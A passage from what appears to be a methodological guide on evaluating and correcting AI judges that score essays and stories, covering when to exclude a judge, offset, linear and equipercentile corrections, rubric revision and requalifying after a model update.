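Two recent panels dropped an assessor instead. For *Sensory variation of landrace peas* (2024), Westling, Leino and colleagues trained 12 students for 20 hours to describe traditional Swedish peas. They excluded one whose repeatability was unsatisfactory in both final evaluations, but don't give the individual results or show what the exclusion changed. They call a mean square error "good" below the 75th percentile and "bad" above the 95th. If those percentiles come from the panel's own errors, some results will count as bad however well the panel performs.

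Chen, Olarte Mantilla and colleagues (2025), in *Sensory Profiling of Burdekin Plum Leathers and Consumer Acceptability*, studied five dried-fruit snacks that mixed apple with different amounts of Burdekin plum, an Australian native fruit. Twelve assessors scored 23 attributes three times each, and one assessor's repeat scores agreed less closely than the others'. Chen and colleagues removed that assessor, and one reason they give is that the differences in dark fruit aroma then became statistically significant.

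The result is plausible because the snacks ranged from 20% to 100% plum. But a team that removes whichever assessor's scores prevent an expected result has 12 chances to get it, and the p-value doesn't account for that. Poor repeatability alone would have justified removing the assessor if the researchers had set a limit before looking at the results.

### When to exclude a judge

Dropping the judges who disagree can produce agreement even when the scores are random. If ten judges each rank four stories at random, there is an 89% chance that at least two choose the same order. A team that kept only the judges who matched would report perfect agreement.

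Agreement with other AI judges is a weak reason to keep a judge. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that AI judges agreed with one another more than they agreed with people, by 0.09 to 0.15 on its measure of agreement, so a judge that disagrees with the others may be the one that agrees most with human readers.

Human labels give a better reason, though even a judge that is usually wrong can be informative. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, explains this with an ideal weight for each judge's vote,

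weight = ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the judge's accuracy and the judges' errors are independent. A judge that is right 70% of the time gets a weight of 0.85. One that is right 30% of the time gets −0.85, so its vote counts for the opposite verdict and is just as useful. Only a judge at 50% gets no weight. By this reasoning, J4 in the vividness example would be useful once the team knew that it reliably reversed the order.

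Li also compared full panels with panels of only the most accurate judges. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of responses with objectively correct answers, the best three judges together were right on 80.3% of pairs, compared with 73.9% for all 38. But after recalibrating the panels' probabilities, Li concluded that keeping every judge was better. The full panel's average penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the correct answer, was 0.016, compared with 0.019 for the best five.

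Those penalties look too low. An average of 0.016 is possible only if the panel favoured the correct answer on at least 97% of pairs, and rescaling one probability per pair shouldn't raise accuracy that far from 73.9%. It could if the correct answer nearly always had the same label in the data, because the calibration could then learn to predict that label regardless of the judges' verdicts. The results before recalibration are therefore safer to rely on, and they support dropping inaccurate judges when a team needs only a verdict.

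The reasons for excluding a judge shouldn't depend on the result a team hopes to find. A team can exclude a judge that scores the same passage inconsistently, scores the reference passages in the wrong order, or often returns no usable score. Li suggests requiring usable verdicts in at least 90% of replies. The team should set its limits in advance and apply them to the results of a separate test.

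### Correcting the scores afterwards

Sunkavalli tested three corrections on the Brazilian essays, after finishing the preregistered analysis. Each correction comes from anchors, in this case essays with human scores:

- **Offset:** corrected score = score + (human average − judge's average)
- **Linear:** corrected score = human average + b × (score − judge's average)
- **Equipercentile:** corrected score = the human score with the same percentile rank. If 30% of the judge's scores are below 450 and 30% of the human scores are below 600, a 450 becomes a 600.

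Sunkavalli worked out each correction on one group of essays and measured the error on 400 others, repeating this with 200 random splits. The errors are root mean squares on the 1,000-point scale, averaged over the judges.

| Correction | Anchors | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Offset | 10 | 167 |
| Offset | 30 | 162 |
| Offset | 100 | 160 |
| Linear | 100 | 154 |
| Equipercentile | 100 | 178 |

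Ten anchors provided most of the benefit of an offset, and the advantage of the linear correction was too small to be certain. The human scores had a standard deviation of about 180 points, so giving every essay the average human score would have produced an error of about 180, which is smaller than the typical judge's error before correction.

The error that remains depends mostly on the correlation, r, between the judge's scores and the human scores, which averaged .515. If s is the standard deviation of the human scores, then

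best-fitting line: error = s√(1 − r²) = 154

correction that matches the spread of the human scores: error = s√(2(1 − r)) = 177.

These values are almost identical to Sunkavalli's results for the linear and equipercentile corrections. Linear equating usually means choosing b to match the two spreads, but the 154 fits the line with the smallest error. Sunkavalli attributes the equipercentile method's larger error to overfitting, but the formula predicts a larger error even without overfitting.

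The best-fitting line is the better correction for estimating one essay's score. It pulls scores towards the average, because a judge whose scores have a correlation of about .5 with human scores gives little reason to predict an extreme score. As a result, the corrected scores have only about half the spread of the human ones. Equipercentile correction keeps the human spread, which matters to a school that reports how many students reached each level, but it makes the errors for individual students larger.

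Even a corrected judge made many mistakes near a pass mark. With the mark at 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1% before correction. After an offset based on 100 anchors, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so 26% of the essays still got the wrong result. The linear correction gave the same figures, and the equipercentile correction left 28% wrong.

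Errors in the human scores explain some of this. But on one set of English essays, the first marker wrongly failed only 4% of the essays when judged against a second trained marker's scores. The uncorrected AI judges wrongly failed between 11% and 86%. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the judges should make pass-or-fail decisions unassisted.

Averaging repeated calls is no substitute for a correction. With k calls per essay,

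mean squared error = bias² + V(essay) + V(run)/k.

The bias is the judge's average difference from the human scores. V(essay) covers lasting disagreements about particular essays, including mistakes in the human scores, and V(run) is the variation between calls. More calls reduce only the contribution of V(run). Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a bias of −189 points and an error of 243 with three calls. If its V(run) equals the average for all the judges, its error would be about 246 with one call and 242 with an unlimited number. Removing the bias would cut the error to about 153. Likewise, the 11 votes that Yagubyan recommends for a stable pairwise verdict recover the judge's own majority verdict, which may be wrong.

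On a short scale, a correction can make the ranking of items less accurate by giving different scores the same value. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) calibrated Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores for the completeness of summaries, which turned many 5s into 4s. On one dataset, the rank correlation with human scores fell from .62 to .54.

### Changing the judge

To reduce halo, the developer has to change how the judge scores. Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper judges score 125 essays again, with a separate call for each of the five criteria. The median halo correlation fell from .31 to .16, and the correlation fell for five of the six judges. Separate calls make the profile of an essay's strengths and weaknesses more informative, but this result doesn't show that the scores are closer to human ones.

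Fine-tuning may provide some of the same benefit without the extra calls. In *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), Qwen3-32B checked medical conversations against lists of criteria. When it checked all the criteria in one call, its verdicts fully matched those from separate calls for only 36% of the conversations. The researchers then trained several models to make their combined verdicts more like their separate ones. The share of full matches rose for the smaller Qwen3-8B, from 22% to 34% on the medical conversations and from 22% to 59% on scientific answers, but stayed at 36% for Qwen3-32B on the medical conversations. The training used no human scores, so the models also learned any bias in their separate verdicts.

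Revising a rubric can make judges agree more with each other without making them more accurate. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges apply rubrics divided into short clauses. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrote the clauses that caused the most disagreement, without seeing any human scores. On a set of news summaries, Krippendorff's alpha between the judges rose from .577 to .646, but their agreement with experts (Kendall's tau) was .501 before and .494 after. On two other datasets, the revisions had no clear effect on either kind of agreement.

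Han and Kim point out that an editor given only the judges' disagreements can settle on one reading of an ambiguous clause but has no evidence of which reading the experts intended. They recommend using disagreement to find unclear clauses, and human scores or the original instructions to decide how to rewrite them.

In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) had a reasoning model score each item 16 times and kept an explanation that had led to the same score a human gave. A model then turned these explanations into a more detailed rubric. With this rubric, four commercial models' average tau with human scores rose from .316 to .361 on new items from eight scoring tasks, and the intraclass correlation between the models rose from .580 to .621. For how engaging short stories were, tau with human scores rose from .303 to .380 while the correlation between the models fell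 from .883 to .810, so a developer who measured only agreement between the models would have rejected the improvement.

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned a small open model on the explanations and scores. Its average tau rose from .197 to .281, compared with .191 after training on the scores alone. For stories, tau for complexity rose from .177 to .463, but tau for engagement fell from .275 to .048. They had removed items on which people disagreed widely from several of the datasets, so the gains may be smaller on ordinary material.

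Adding examples often helps but can do harm. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) found that representative examples and extra context brought AI and human scores closer, while more complex rubrics tended to push them apart. For judges that discriminate poorly between levels, the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that examples near the boundary between two levels reduce confusion between them.

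*Who judges the judges?* (2026) added five scored examples per criterion to the prompts of four small models. Agreement with the reference labels rose by 5 to 12 percentage points for three of them. The fourth model's agreement barely changed overall, because a gain of 44 points on one criterion offset losses on others, including a loss of 30 points on one. The test had only 44 cases, so the exact figures are uncertain.

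If better prompts aren't enough, the developer can replace the model. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) studied a judge that checked AI-written database queries. Four new prompts changed the kind of mistake GPT-4o-mini made, but none raised its agreement with people to the level of a Qwen model, which had a kappa of 0.72. However, *PromptOps* (2026) notes that choosing a more capable judge doesn't by itself remove order bias or a preference for longer answers.

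### Requalifying on new items

Adding an offset to a judge's scores doesn't change its repeatability or discrimination, so the developer only needs to check that the offset works on new stories. Changing the rubric, examples, weights or model can affect every aspect of the judge's performance, so the developer has to repeat the whole qualifying test.

The test must use stories that played no part in the change. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) needed a judge to score how faithfully AI-written sentences expressed a set of facts. They adjusted the prompt using 540 texts they had scored themselves, with DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview as the judge. DeepSeek's weighted kappa was .555 on those texts but only .350 on 108 new ones. Three other models used the same prompt, one of them at two reasoning settings, and their kappas changed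 by at most .05, so harder texts alone don't explain DeepSeek's drop. Its score on the first set overstated how well it would judge new texts.

The choice of judge also affected the study's main result. Kochelka and colleagues wanted to know whether models express false facts less faithfully than true ones. DeepSeek scored the sentences about false facts 0.177 points lower on a five-point scale, while Kimi K3, the judge they finally chose, scored them only 0.049 points lower. A single agreement figure wouldn't reveal this kind of bias. The qualifying test for a story judge should compare its errors across genres, and between stories by people and by AI.

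Samples used to adjust a judge can end up in its test results in less obvious ways. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), a program chose examples for a judge's prompt from 20 human-scored samples. On ten other samples, agreement rose from 0.80 to 0.86. The judge's bias on completeness also shrank from −0.12 to −0.08, as seven half-point disagreements became five. But seven half-point disagreements average 0.12 only across all 30 samples, so the bias figures appear to include the 20 from which the program chose its examples.

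A team therefore needs three separate sets of human-scored stories: one for revising the judge, one for qualifying it, and one, the anchors, for monitoring it. If the judge fails the qualifying test and the team edits the prompt in response, those stories have been used for revision, so the next test needs new ones.

The new stories should also be as hard to judge as those in normal use, because most of the judges Norman and colleagues studied were less consistent on harder pairs.

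### When an update lowers scores by 133 points

Suppose a school marks practice essays with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and sets the pass mark at 600 out of 1,000. Its service provider then switches to Sonnet 4.6. The school is invented, but the figures for the two models come from Sunkavalli.

**Alarm.** The school rescores 20 anchor essays and finds that the average has fallen by 133 points. Even if the differences between two versions have a standard deviation of 104 points, the largest Sunkavalli found, the standard error is 23 points. The fall is nearly six standard errors, so chance is a very unlikely explanation, and the school stops releasing marks.

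**Diagnosis.** The school's records show the same prompt and settings but a new model version. If Sonnet 4.5 is still available, the school runs the anchors through it again to confirm that the old scores return. It then has the new version score 100 essays that humans have marked. The correlation with the human marks is .53, up from .51, so the new version ranks essays about as well as the old one. But its average difference from those marks has gone from −56 to −189, so the fault is that it scores too severely. The school also checks whether weak and strong essays fell by similar amounts, because a single offset only works if they did.

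**Re-equating.** Adding 133 points to the new scores would make them comparable with last year's, but both sets would still be 56 points too low. The school instead adds 189 to the new scores and 56 to last year's, which puts both on the human scale. In Sunkavalli's simulation, correcting each version with 100 anchors reduced the false decline from 133 points to an average of 0.1. The remaining error would be within about 13 points in 95% of cases.

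**Retest.** The school has people mark another 100 essays that it hasn't used in any earlier step. The corrected scores should have an error of about 153 points, down from 243. Their average difference from the human marks should be close to zero, but with 100 essays it could be up to 30 points off by chance. The school also repeats its checks of replicates, halo and each type of essay question.

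**Release.** The corrected judge is good enough to track the average standard of writing from year to year, but not to decide who passes. With an error of 153 points, an essay with a corrected score of 700 has roughly a one-in-four chance of a human mark below 600, so the school leaves pass decisions to teachers. It stores the offset with the model version, stays on that version if the service allows it, and records a new baseline for the anchors. Teachers also review every essay the judge failed between the update and the alarm.
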